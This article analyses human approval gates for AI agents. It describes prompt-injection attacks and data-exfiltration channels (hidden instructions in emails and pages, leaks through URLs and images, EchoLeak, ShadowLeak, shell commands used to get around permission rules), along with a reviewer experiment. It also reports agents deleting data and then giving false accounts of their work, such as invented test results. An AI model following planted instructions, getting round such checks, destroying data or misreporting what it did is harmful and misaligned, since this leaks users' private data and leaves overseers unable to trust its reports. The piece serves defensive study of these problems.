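# Human approval of AI agents' outbound actions, and why reviewers miss data theft

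## Outbound actions, planted instructions and the approval step

Human approval of outbound actions is a safeguard for AI agents, the programs that send email, book travel or edit files on a person's behalf. Before an agent does something that affects anything outside the user's own environment, it shows the user the planned action and waits for them to approve or refuse it. One purpose of this step is to catch data theft. Attackers can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and an agent that reads them may collect private data and send it out while appearing to do its assigned task. How much the approval step helps depends on how often a leak triggers an approval request and how often the user refuses it.

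### Agents and tool calls

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses the term "agent" for a system that joins a language model to ordinary software so that it can run external tools. An agent carries out tasks with tools such as email, a browser or a command line. For example, it can read a calendar, find a free hour and send a meeting invitation, whereas a chatbot can only suggest a time. OpenAI's personal agent of September 2026 schedules meetings, makes travel arrangements and debugs computer systems, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*.

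The model only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and gives the details the tool needs. For an email, these would be the recipient, subject, body and any attachment. An ordinary program around the model reads the request, runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then writes its next tool call, and a long task can take dozens of them.

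An outbound action sends information out of the user's own environment or has an effect beyond it. Many of an agent's tool calls do neither, such as opening a file, searching a mailbox or adding up a column. OpenAI's help page *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* gives examples of actions that may need extra review, including sending an email or a comment, changing who can see a file, making a purchase and sharing health or identity information.

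### How text in an email can redirect an agent

A model receives the user's request and the emails, pages and documents it fetches as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which sentences carry the user's authority. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models will follow a stranger's instructions in this content as readily as the user's. Anyone who can get text into the sequence therefore has some chance of steering the model.

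This is prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if the user had given them. Willison coined the term in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

Another help page, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, gives the example of a user who asks the agent to find a restaurant for a group dinner and lets it check their calendar and recent emails. One of the web pages the agent visits contains a malicious comment. If the agent follows the instructions in the comment, it fetches a password reset code from the user's inbox and sends it to the attacker's site. It may well still find the user a restaurant.

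An attacker can plant instructions without access to the user's computer. OpenAI lists emails, attachments, calendar invites, shared documents, forum posts and arbitrary web pages among the places where an agent may encounter untrusted instructions. Planted instructions do not work every time, because a model can respond differently to the same input. A 2025 attack on ChatGPT, which outside researchers reported to OpenAI, was designed to steal an employee's name and address and worked in half of the tests.

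Exfiltration is the sending of private data to someone not entitled to it. Willison argues that an attacker can easily make an agent do this when it combines three capabilities: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. An attacker can't instruct an agent that reads nothing a stranger could have written, and an agent without private data has nothing worth stealing. An agent that can't communicate externally may still go wrong, but it can't send the data out.

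A single tool can supply all three. Willison's example is a connector for GitHub, the code-hosting site, which could read public issues that anyone can file, open private code stores, and publish proposed changes where an outsider could read them. He also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and more than a dozen other products in which researchers found this kind of attack. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. That remedy does less for people who connect tools from different makers themselves, since no one vendor controls the combination. Willison advises them to avoid the combination. His advice is sound, but following it would keep agents out of much office work, which consists of reading what outsiders send, looking something up in private records and writing back.

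### The invoice example

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an office case of this kind and also uses it to illustrate the prompts in an experiment on reviewers. In it, an agent has to reconcile invoices from suppliers and report the result to an outside auditor, but the user has told it to send "summary totals only". Partway through, the agent reads a vendor's note containing planted instructions and copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks the user for permission to send the file to the auditor.

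All three of Willison's conditions hold, because the invoices are private, an outsider wrote the vendor's note, and the agent can send files. The task is also ordinary. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* gives reconciling invoices as an example of a task to hand to its agent.

The approval request looks fine to the user, who has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file has an ordinary name. But the file contains the raw rows that the user had said to hold back. Sending it would be exfiltration even though the auditor is not a thief, because the auditor was entitled only to the totals. A careful reviewer might spot a stranger's address in a cruder attack, but to catch this one, the reviewer has to connect the attachment with the rows the agent built it from and with an instruction given at the start of the task.

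### How an approval gate works

An approval gate is a point at which the agent cannot act until a person says yes. The model first writes a tool call, in this case one that would send report.csv to the auditor. The surrounding program holds the call and checks it against the applicable settings. If those settings require consent, the task pauses.

The reviewer, who is often the agent's own user, then sees an approval prompt and has to answer it. In ChatGPT, the prompt is a card that describes the app and the proposed action. xAI's *Use Grok Bot* describes a similar card that shows the proposed operation and its inputs, and advises the user to check the target, scope and values before approving.

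The reviewer then makes a decision, and OpenAI's cards may offer options to deny the action, allow it once, or allow a whole class of later actions on the same account without asking again. The last option creates a standing rule. Standing rules are set in advance and can allow matching actions, block them or send them to the reviewer. The agent performs the action only if the reviewer approves it. After a refusal, the user can have the agent try another way.

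Approval means little unless the action that runs is the one the reviewer saw. Hossain and colleagues therefore tie each approval in their design to the exact tool, file and recipient under review, and check again if any of these change. xAI notes that an approval controls the proposed action and does not reverse work already done. By the time the invoice prompt appears, the agent has already copied the raw rows into report.csv, so a refusal keeps the file from leaving but does not undo the copying.

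In the most familiar form of approval, the user confirms a single action. OpenAI's cloud browser asks in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a manual mode that can ask before every action and lets the user allow it once, allow everything on that website, or deny it.

Plan approval lets the user authorize several actions with one decision. In the older version of Anthropic's browser side panel, the agent drafts a plan that names the websites it will use and its approach, and the user approves the plan or asks for changes. The agent then works on its own within the plan, but it still stops before sensitive steps such as downloading a file or entering sensitive information into a page. Plan approval is weak against prompt injection because the user approves the plan before the agent reads the content that may contain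 planted instructions. The user would have been right to approve a plan to read the invoices, compute the totals and email the auditor, because the agent had not yet read the vendor's note.

Active supervision requires the user to be present while the agent works. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the safety document for a browser agent released that July, describes a version called "Watch Mode". When the agent was using its visual browser in a sensitive setting, such as a logged-in email or bank account, it paused if the user became inactive or moved away from the conversation. OpenAI built a similar pause for financial sites into the agent in Atlas, its web browser. This is looser than a gate, because the agent can act without approval as long as someone is there, and the user has to notice trouble and step in. OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent. Its current cloud browser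 can keep working after the user has closed the computer, and pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation.

Single-action prompts remain widespread. Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent user decisions at least some of the time. The exception was ChatGPT's agent mode, where they found no way to set permissions for the remote browser.

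### Why developers put a person in the path

Developers adopted the approval step partly because nobody knows how to make a model ignore planted instructions every time. The system card for ChatGPT agent reports that, in test attacks on the visual browser, the model ignored 78 percent of attempts to steal data already in its conversation and 67 percent of attempts that required it to fetch the data first. These tests measured the model without the filters and confirmations around it, and the product is no longer available, so the figures don't show how current agents perform. Still, failures at these rates give a developer reason to add a check after the model. OpenAI listed user confirmations as a defence against prompt injection, alongside safety training, automated monitors and restrictions on network access, and had done much the same for Operator, an earlier browser agent.

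The same approval prompt is also meant to catch agents' ordinary mistakes. OpenAI trained ChatGPT agent to ask before completing a purchase or sending an email, and gave two examples of mistakes: buying the wrong product, and entering personal details in a form where the user did not expect to share them. A user who wanted blue shoes can see that the agent has picked red ones, but in an attack, someone else has influenced what the agent proposes and may have made it look normal.

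A better argument for asking the user is that the right answer often depends on who the user is. Michael and Roesner consider a fixed policy that lets passport details go only to recognised airlines. It would frustrate a traveller who wants to use a small specialist booking service, and it would still allow the details to be sent for a traveller who never wants them shared. "Summary totals only" is also a restriction that depends on the user. No developer could have built it into the product beforehand, and the person who set it is usually the one reading the approval prompt.

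An approval step is also simple to add and does not depend on recognising the attack. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* states that agents built by companies in ChatGPT workspaces need human approval by default for actions that write or change data, although the agent's author can change this setting. OpenAI's instructions for the same agents give unintended exfiltration as a reason to require approval. The drawback is that each request interrupts the reviewer, and frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, in which reviewers give less attention to each prompt as prompts accumulate.

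### What can happen at a prompt, and how to count it

A request is either harmful or harmless, and the reviewer either refuses it or approves it. That gives four outcomes.

| | Reviewer refuses | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | The leak stops | The data leaves |
| **Harmless request** | Legitimate work stalls | Legitimate work goes ahead |

The catch rate is the share of harmful requests shown to reviewers that they refuse, and the false refusal rate is the same share for harmless requests. Hossain and colleagues report approval rates instead. If reviewers approve 30 percent of harmful requests, the catch rate is 70 percent, and if they approve 90 percent of harmless requests, the false refusal rate is 10 percent.

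Neither the catch rate nor the false-refusal rate means much alone. A reviewer could get a perfect catch rate by refusing everything, but the agent could then never send anything. Approving everything would avoid false refusals but provide no protection. Hossain and colleagues use both measures because a redesigned prompt could appear to improve safety merely by making people refuse more of whatever they see.

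The catch rate also leaves out every leak that no reviewer saw. An agent may send data through an action that its settings do not treat as needing consent, or under a standing rule that the user created weeks earlier. The protection that the gate gives is therefore a product:

**share of leaks stopped = share of leaks that raise a prompt × catch rate**

A leak here is an outbound action that would deliver private data to someone not entitled to it if it ran. The count starts after planted text has already misled the agent, so attacks that the model ignored do not enter into it, and neither do leaks that some automated check blocks by itself. With those set aside the relation is exact, because the reviewer stops a leak only when a prompt appears and the reviewer refuses. In the notation of probability:

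P(stopped | leak) = P(prompt | leak) × P(refusal | prompt, leak)

The last term, the catch rate, has to be measured on the leaks that actually reach reviewers. A study of how often people refuse blatantly suspicious requests may be a poor guide to how often they would catch a case like report.csv.

As a hypothetical example of the formula, suppose that misled agents attempt 100 leaks, 80 of them trigger an approval prompt, and reviewers refuse 60 percent of the harmful requests they see. The approval step then stops 48 of the 100 leaks (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48). Of the 52 that get out, reviewers approved 32. The other 20 never triggered a prompt, so even a reviewer who refused every harmful request would not have stopped them.

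Asking for approval of every action can lower the catch rate, because reviewers also see many more prompts for harmless actions. If all 100 leaks triggered prompts but the catch rate dropped to 45 percent, the gate would stop 45 leaks, three fewer than before.

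## Which outbound actions reach a reviewer

In the hypothetical example above, 20 of the 100 leaks never triggered a prompt. The real number depends on the settings of the program around the model. Vendors choose the initial settings, and many users then change them to get fewer prompts. Some routes by which data can leave have had no approval gate.

### How the program decides whether to ask

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, is a useful example because Anthropic has published its rules and some figures on how people use them. The agent does much of its work in the shell, a text command line that can run any program on the computer.

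Claude Code has standing rules that deny an action, ask for approval or allow it. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks them in that order and applies the first match, so a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. It also has a built-in list of read-only shell commands, such as those that list a folder, print a file or search for a word. With a few exceptions, these run without a prompt.

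What happens to everything else depends on the permission mode, a setting that applies to the whole session. Anthropic describes several, including these five:

| Mode | Actions that no standing rule covers |
|---|---|
| **Manual** | The user decides on most file edits, shell commands and network access |
| **Accept edits** | File edits and common file commands in the project folder run, and the user decides on most of the rest |
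| **Auto** | File edits in the project folder run, and a second model judges most of the rest |
| **Don't ask** | The program refuses anything that would have raised a prompt |
| **Bypass permissions** | Almost everything runs immediately |

The "don't ask" mode is strict despite its name. It is meant for automated jobs, where nobody is there to answer.

Other coding agents have different defaults. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how such agents damage and leak files, compared six of them. Cursor, OpenCode and OpenAI's Codex let the agent change files inside the project without asking, while Claude Code, Copilot in the VS Code editor and Google's Gemini CLI asked first. Most of the six also came with a list of text patterns that determines which shell commands run, which are blocked and which need a decision. Claude Code's list had about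 150 rules and OpenCode's had 10, while Cursor had no default list. A command that raises a prompt in one product may therefore run without one in another.

These filters match only the text of a command, but different commands can have the same effect, and a command's effect can change with its details. Zhong and colleagues counted this as a cause in 52 of the 290 public reports they studied. In 77 reports, the agent could use the shell to get around a rule that covered only its built-in tools. For example, an agent barred from opening a file with its file reader could print the same file with a shell command.

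Microsoft blocks known methods of exfiltration and relies on the user's consent where it cannot sufficiently detect or prevent the harm (Microsoft, 2025). For example, Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. This approach spares the reviewer many approval requests, but it works only if the vendor has anticipated every channel.

### Standing rules outlast the decision that created them

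A Claude Code prompt for a shell command often includes the option "Yes, and don't ask again", which names what it will cover. Choosing it saves an allow rule in a settings file for that project, and the rule applies to every later session in that project. Permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. If the command is `npm test`, which runs a project's tests, the rule covers `npm test` with anything after it. When one line joins several commands, choosing the option once can save up to five rules.

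Users can also write rules by hand, with an asterisk standing for any text. The rule `git log *` allows only commands that show a project's history, whereas `git *` allows everything the version-control program git can do, including uploading the project to another server.

Like plan approval, a standing rule is set before the agent has read any planted instructions, but it lasts longer than a plan. If a user allows a command in March because it suits that day's work, the rule still allows it in June, when the agent may be running it because of instructions a stranger planted.

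### How far users loosen the settings

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a shell allow rule by hand, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That share was rising by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62 percent of users had either used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and 25 percent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

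Anthropic published these numbers to explain why it was replacing most prompts with automated review, so it had a reason to choose striking ones. The 62 percent figure is the hardest to interpret because it combines people who once clicked "don't ask again" for a test command with people who switch off every prompt every day. None of the figures measures the number of actions or leaks.

The figure for sessions does allow a rough calculation. If misled agents attempt leaks equally often in all interactive sessions, about a quarter of the attempts would happen in sessions that started in bypass mode, where almost nothing raises a prompt. If those sessions stayed in that mode, the first factor in the formula could hardly exceed 0.75, and standing rules would lower it further. With the 60 percent catch rate from the earlier example, reviewers would stop at most about 45 of every 100 attempted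 leaks.

Zhong and colleagues show what can go wrong without approval prompts, using 290 reports on 13 agents from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review were a cause in 105 of them, and in 80 the user had let the agent act without asking, often through what programmers call "YOLO mode". These users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. One Cursor user turned off deletion protection so the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

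The study can't be used to estimate the risk of auto-approval, because nobody knows how many sessions ran without prompts and ended well. Its reports are also mostly about destruction. Of the 207 that describe confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, 44 percent involved overwriting, 39 percent deletion and 17 percent leaked secrets. Leaks are probably underrepresented, though. People tend to notice when their files disappear, but the cases that affected users never discovered typically involved stolen credentials, and security researchers reported them.

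From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and Team plans, unless the user had chosen otherwise. It is now the default for interactive sessions on nearly all accounts. A person still gets a prompt when an ask rule applies, or after the second model has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Few leaks in such a session would reach a reviewer, so protection depends mainly on how good the automated check is.

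### Are users choosing sensibly?

These users may know their own work and have weighed the risk. A programmer who approves the same test command for the fiftieth time learns nothing from the prompt, and Claude Code users approve 97 percent of the prompts they see anyway. Automatically approving that one command gives up little oversight and saves attention for less routine requests.

Even bypass mode can be reasonable. Anthropic advises using it only in isolated environments where the agent can't do damage, and some of the sessions in the 25 percent may have run in one. But isolation protects less against exfiltration than against deletion, because any private data in the environment can still leave if the network connection is open.

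An interpreter is a program, such as Python, that runs whatever code it receives. If a rule lets the agent start Python with any input, the agent can write a short program that reads a private file and sends it to any address, and no approval prompt will appear. Anthropic describes rules that cover a whole interpreter as "essentially equivalent in practice" to allowing every shell command.

Rules this broad also seem to be very common. Anthropic reports that 5 percent allow any shell command and another 43 percent have interpreter rules. The more natural reading is that these are shares of all active users, which would mean that nearly everyone who wrote a rule by hand wrote one that permits almost anything. If they are shares of only the people who wrote rules, about half did. Probably not all of these people meant to authorize uploads. Someone who adds a rule for Python probably wants the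 agent to stop asking about routine scripts, and nothing in the rule refers to the network.

Claude Code's auto mode suspends rules that allow any shell command or a whole interpreter, because those would let actions skip the automated check. It keeps narrow rules, such as the one for `npm test`. The broad rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

A narrow rule is safer, but it still permits more than its wording suggests. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, a user who approves a routine-looking prompt to run a project's setup script authorizes whatever code the script contains. Rules meant to limit where data goes can also miss requests written in a different form, so Anthropic warns against trying to restrict a general download command to one website by matching its text. It recommends blocking such commands and giving the agent a separate web tool that works only with named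 sites. Where the restriction must hold, it also recommends network limits outside the agent.

### When reading a page also sends data

An agent may send data out without asking the user for approval, even if the user has never loosened a setting. To fetch a web page, a computer sends the page's full address to the server that hosts it, and the address can contain data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. An attacker who gets an agent to request an address containing a private detail can then read that detail in the site's log. The software may make the request in the background, when it loads an image or previews a link, and the user may never notice.

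Microsoft lists several such channels. A browser automatically loads images in the assistant's answer, so a leak through an image needs no action from the user. A leak through a link needs a click, but the user has no reason to think that clicking approves a data transfer. If outsiders can see some effect of a tool call, they can also learn something from whether the agent makes the call, though only one bit at a time.

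Approval systems tend to allow reading with little scrutiny, and fetching a page is easy to class as reading. Auto mode in Claude Code, for example, allows read-only web requests by default. It has a separate rule against sending sensitive data to outside addresses, so the second model has to detect when a request that looks like reading also sends such data.

### Two leaks in which nobody was asked

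EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their organization's emails, files and chats. The research group Aim Labs found the flaw and describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025). The attacker only had to send an employee an email. If Copilot later drew on that email to answer the employee's question, private data could leak without the employee clicking or approving anything. Anything in the model's context was at risk, including the chat history and the documents and messages Copilot had fetched to answer the question.

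Ravia knew of no administrator setting or user behaviour that could have prevented the attack. There was no obvious place for an approval prompt, since the employee had asked a question and Copilot was displaying the answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs contacted Microsoft in January 2025 and that Microsoft finished the patch in May. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited EchoLeak in the wild.

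ShadowLeak affected Deep Research, the ChatGPT agent that works through many sources and writes a report. Radware, the security company that found the flaw, attributes it in *ShadowLeak* (2025) to the combination of a connected Gmail account and permission to browse the web, which meets all three of Willison's conditions. Again, the attacker only had to send an email. Radware reports that once the agent had processed the email, it sent private data out by itself, and the user saw no sign of this.

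This appears to be the attack mentioned earlier, which targeted an employee's name and address. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a test in which the user asked for deep research on the day's emails. That request was the user's only decision, and it came before the agent opened the attacker's message. An employer monitoring its own network would not have seen the leak either, because the data left from OpenAI's servers. Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI told Radware on 3 September that it had been fixed. In January 2026, Radware (2026) announced another ChatGPT flaw, ZombieAgent, which could also let attackers send data out from OpenAI's servers.

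### Adding a gate to the missing channel

OpenAI has since added a check for whether the exact address an agent tries to visit was already public. It keeps an index of public addresses, built without access to anyone's conversations. An agent can automatically load any address in the index, because an address that existed independently of the conversation is unlikely to contain the user's private data. Otherwise, the agent has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation. OpenAI also considered allowing only well-known websites, but many of these can forward a visitor to another site, and a strict list would produce so many false alarms that people would learn to click through them.

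By March 2026, the same mechanism covered searches and page visits in Deep Research. When it detects that a request would send information from the conversation to a third party, it either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request. Reviewers can now see some leaks that would once have been invisible. However, OpenAI's guarantee covers only data that would leak through the URL when the agent fetches something. Data in an email or an uploaded file needs a separate check.

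Notion, which makes a workplace app for notes and documents, took a similar step. After a researcher showed in September 2025 that a malicious PDF could make Notion's agents leak data, the company began requiring approval before an agent opens a suspicious link or one the model has generated, The Decoder (2025) reported. PromptArmor's *Notion AI* describes a later flaw in the same product, in which the assistant saved its edits to a document before the user had approved them, making exfiltration possible. Notion has fixed this too. While the flaw existed, a user could refuse an edit after the data had gone, so in the formula such a leak counts as one that raised no prompt.

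## What the approval prompt shows the reviewer

When an outbound action triggers an approval prompt, the reviewer can stop a leak only by recognising it. Even an attentive reviewer needs certain facts to do that, and many prompts omit most of them.

### What a reviewer needs to know

To recognise a leak, the reviewer needs to know exactly what would leave and where it would go. Often they also need the data's provenance, the record of which sources a piece of data or an instruction came from. And they need to know what the user originally allowed, because the same transfer can be right in one task and forbidden in another. In the invoice example, the agent asks to send report.csv to the auditor. A prompt that names the tool, the file and the recipient fully covers only one of these points:

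| What the reviewer needs to know | In the invoice example | On the prompt? |
|---|---|---|
| **Exact content** | Raw invoice rows | Only the file name |
| **Destination** | The external auditor | Yes |
| **Provenance** | Rows that the agent copied after reading a vendor's note | No |
| **What the user allowed** | "Summary totals only" | No |

The destination is also the only one of the four that gives no cause for concern. The user wrote the restriction and may remember it, but the prompt can appear dozens of tool calls later, while the user is doing something else. It matters where the instruction came from, as well as where the data came from. A reviewer who learned that the instruction to copy the rows came from a vendor's note would have good reason to refuse, whatever the file contained.

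In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software professionals who use agents and then surveyed 115. Participants understood an agent mainly through what they could review, such as its outputs, file changes and logs. They were less sure what data it used and what else it did that they couldn't see. The researchers found their interviewees partly through their own professional contacts, so the sample may not be typical. But 14 of the 18 used agents daily, and an office worker reconciling invoices probably understands less of what an agent does than they do.

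### What common prompts show

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, 15 of 21 agent products asked for approval while the agent was running. Most of the 15 asked about one command or tool call at a time. Manus, a general-purpose agent, and ChatGPT Actions, which connect ChatGPT to outside services, asked by default for little more than a yes or no. Claude Code showed the raw command, which technical users can often judge but others typically can't.

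Some prompts gave more detail. Claude Code showed file edits as a comparison of the old and new text, Google's Gemini CLI explained the risk when it asked for wider permissions, and GitHub Copilot's agent mode gave an expandable summary. But Wang and colleagues point out that the most detailed displays accompanied file edits and whole plans. The much more common prompts for single commands usually showed one line of raw text.

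A raw command can be hard to read even when it does something simple. Zhong and colleagues counted uninformative approval prompts as a cause in 31 of their 290 reports of agents damaging or leaking files. In their example, a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error message if it didn't, made the replacement and then searched for both the old word and the new one. The reviewer had to read the code to find out that it changed only one word. The prompt included an option to stop asking about the editing command, which can change other files too.

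Short commands, like the one for the setup script mentioned earlier, can hide more than long ones. In another of their examples, the agent runs `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust project, and a malicious package's build script reads the user's SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. Rewording the prompt wouldn't help much, because the program that displays it has no information about what the script will do.

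The 31 reports establish that such prompts contribute to real trouble, but not how common they are.

A plain-language description is easier to read than a command, but the agent may write it, and agents sometimes describe their own work falsely. Of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted to the harm, 68 percent involved an agent that carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Another 11 percent involved one that gave a false account, for example by inventing test results. *Authorization you build*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, recounts how an agent from the software company Replit erased a live database in July 2025 and then wrongly said it could not be restored. The slides advise developers not to treat an agent's own report as evidence. That advice applies even more strongly to prompt injection, where the model describing the action is already following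 someone else's instructions.

Prompts also tend to leave out the user's limits, perhaps because the approval system has no place to store them. In four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tried, users chose permissions from fixed options, such as "Always allow" or "Needs approval". Fixed options like these can't express a limit such as "summary totals only". The user types that limit into the chat, where the model reads it, but the approval system probably never treats it as a rule.

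Approval prompts also don't show where the agent's data came from. Wang and colleagues found eight academic papers that propose labelling data or tools by how far to trust them, but no product that offered users such labels. They suspect that people readily judge whether a particular action is risky but don't naturally think of data sources as trustworthy or untrustworthy. If so, adding a list of sources to each prompt would help less than explaining what the sources mean for the action under review.

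### Violations visible in the request, and cumulative ones

Some violations are visible in the approval prompt itself. If the user has said not to send anything to a certain company and the prompt shows that company as the recipient, the reviewer has enough information to refuse. A designer can help by making the destination more prominent.

A reviewer can recognise a cumulative violation only by connecting the request with earlier steps. Hossain and colleagues' main example is the invoice case, where showing the destination more prominently would only reassure the reviewer, who has already approved the auditor as a recipient.

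Whether a reviewer can spot a violation depends partly on what the prompt shows. If the invoice prompt displayed the contents of report.csv, a reviewer who remembered the restriction could see that the file contained rows instead of totals. A preview would help less with a long attachment that nobody reads to the end, or with data in a form the reviewer doesn't recognise.

### The Cumulative Consent Ledger experiment

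Hossain and colleagues tested how much the contents of a prompt affect people's decisions. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each volunteer made 12 decisions, 960 in all. Half the requests were harmful. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with workflows of up to 12 steps.

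The conventional prompt gave a short description of the action. Another interface added the exact arguments of the tool call, which are the details the agent passes to the tool. The chronological log also included the user's original authorization and a list of the agent's steps.

The fourth interface, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but connected them. It quoted the user's restriction at the top, followed by the file's history with the relevant events highlighted, and a card showing the exact tool, file and recipient. A statement just above the buttons described the combined effect. In the invoice case, the reviewer read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and that approval would send it to the auditor. In a real product, an automated monitor would have to work out the combined effect, but the experiment assumed the statements were correct.

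Hossain and colleagues did not label any request in the ledger as a violation, because the label would have given the ledger's users a fact that the log's users lacked. People had to compare the effect with the restriction themselves.

| | Conventional prompt | Exact arguments | Chronological log | Ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harmful requests approved** | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| **Harmless requests approved** | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
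| **Comprehension accuracy** | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
| **Median decision time** | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| **Workload score** | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

People approved more than half of the harmful requests with the conventional prompt and fewer than a quarter with the ledger. Most of this drop came from adding facts, since the log accounts for 22.5 of the 30.8 percentage points.

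The benefit of organizing those facts is uncertain. After adjusting for task type, workflow length, request order, and differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the rate of harmful approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log. The 95 percent interval runs from a 19.7-point decrease to a 3.8-point increase, so the ledger may work no better than the log. They did not preregister the analysis (publish its plan before seeing the data), and they call it exploratory. People using the ledger decided about five seconds faster than those using the log, but the interval for that difference almost reaches zero.

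The ledger was designed to help reviewers catch cumulative violations, but its users still approved 22 of 80, compared with 29 of 80 for users of the log. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, users of both interfaces approved 7 of 30. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too compressed to explain data that has passed through several files. The groups are small, so none of these comparisons is reliable.

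The ledger also added 17 seconds to the median decision, which would come to roughly 14 minutes over 50 prompts. In the earlier hypothetical example, where 80 of 100 leaks raised a prompt, reviewers would stop 36 leaks with the conventional prompt and about 61 with the ledger. That is a large gain for the extra time, if the catch rates hold outside an experiment. They were measured in sessions of about 20 minutes in which every second request was harmful, conditions very different from ordinary work.

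### When a clearer record reassures people

Other evidence also suggests that a better display can fail to improve decisions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and lists its steps as it goes. One task in the first study was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three of those participants noticed.

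The researchers then tried different ways of summarizing the agent's work. Their final design listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy hardly improved. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than people using the older display were.

The second study suggests a reason, since people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's steps had looked reasonable. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the steps, recognising only 39 percent of wrong answers, compared with 65 percent when the summary listed requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain part of the gap.

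A tidy history of the invoice task would contain mostly sensible steps, and a reviewer could easily take them as evidence that the attachment is safe. The study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because the ledger's users had slightly better-calibrated confidence than the log's users. However, its participants checked finished answers, which is a different task from refusing a leak.

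### Better judgment or more refusals?

Reviewers refused more harmful requests with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, but they also refused more harmless ones (14.2 percent, compared with 8.3 percent). Part of the higher catch rate could therefore come from a general reluctance to approve. Signal detection theory separates this reluctance from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Hossain and colleagues did not use it, but their counts are enough for the calculation.

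Signal detection theory assumes that each request gives the reviewer an impression of how suspicious it is. Harmful requests seem more suspicious on average than harmless ones, but the two groups overlap. The reviewer refuses a request when the impression passes a threshold. In the standard version, the impressions from each group form a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide.

Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. At zero, the reviewer can't tell the groups apart at all. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative c means a lean towards refusing. The formulas are:

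d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false refusal rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false refusal rate)]

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

With the conventional prompt, people refused 45 percent of harmful requests and 8.3 percent of harmless ones. The z values are −0.126 and −1.383. Subtracting the second from the first gives a d′ of 1.26, and half their sum with the sign reversed gives a c of 0.75. The same steps for the other interfaces give these results:

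| Interface | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Conventional prompt** | 45.0% | 8.3% | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| **Exact arguments** | 56.7% | 10.0% | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| **Chronological log** | 67.5% | 12.5% | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| **Ledger** | 75.8% | 14.2% | 1.77 | 0.19 |

On these estimates, people with more information were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and they also refused more readily. If the ledger's users had refused only 8.3 percent of harmless requests, as users of the conventional prompt did, their d′ of 1.77 implies that they would have caught about 65 percent of the harmful ones. So about 20 points of the 31-point rise in the catch rate come from better discrimination, and the other 11 come from a greater willingness to refuse.

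The experiment is good evidence that fuller prompts make people more cautious, but weaker evidence that they make people more discerning. Between the conventional prompt and the ledger, the 95 percent interval for the fall in c, which indicates more caution, runs from about 0.30 to 0.84. The interval for the rise in d′, which indicates better discernment, runs from just below zero to about 1.06. These intervals treat all the decisions as independent, but each person made 12, so the true intervals are probably wider.

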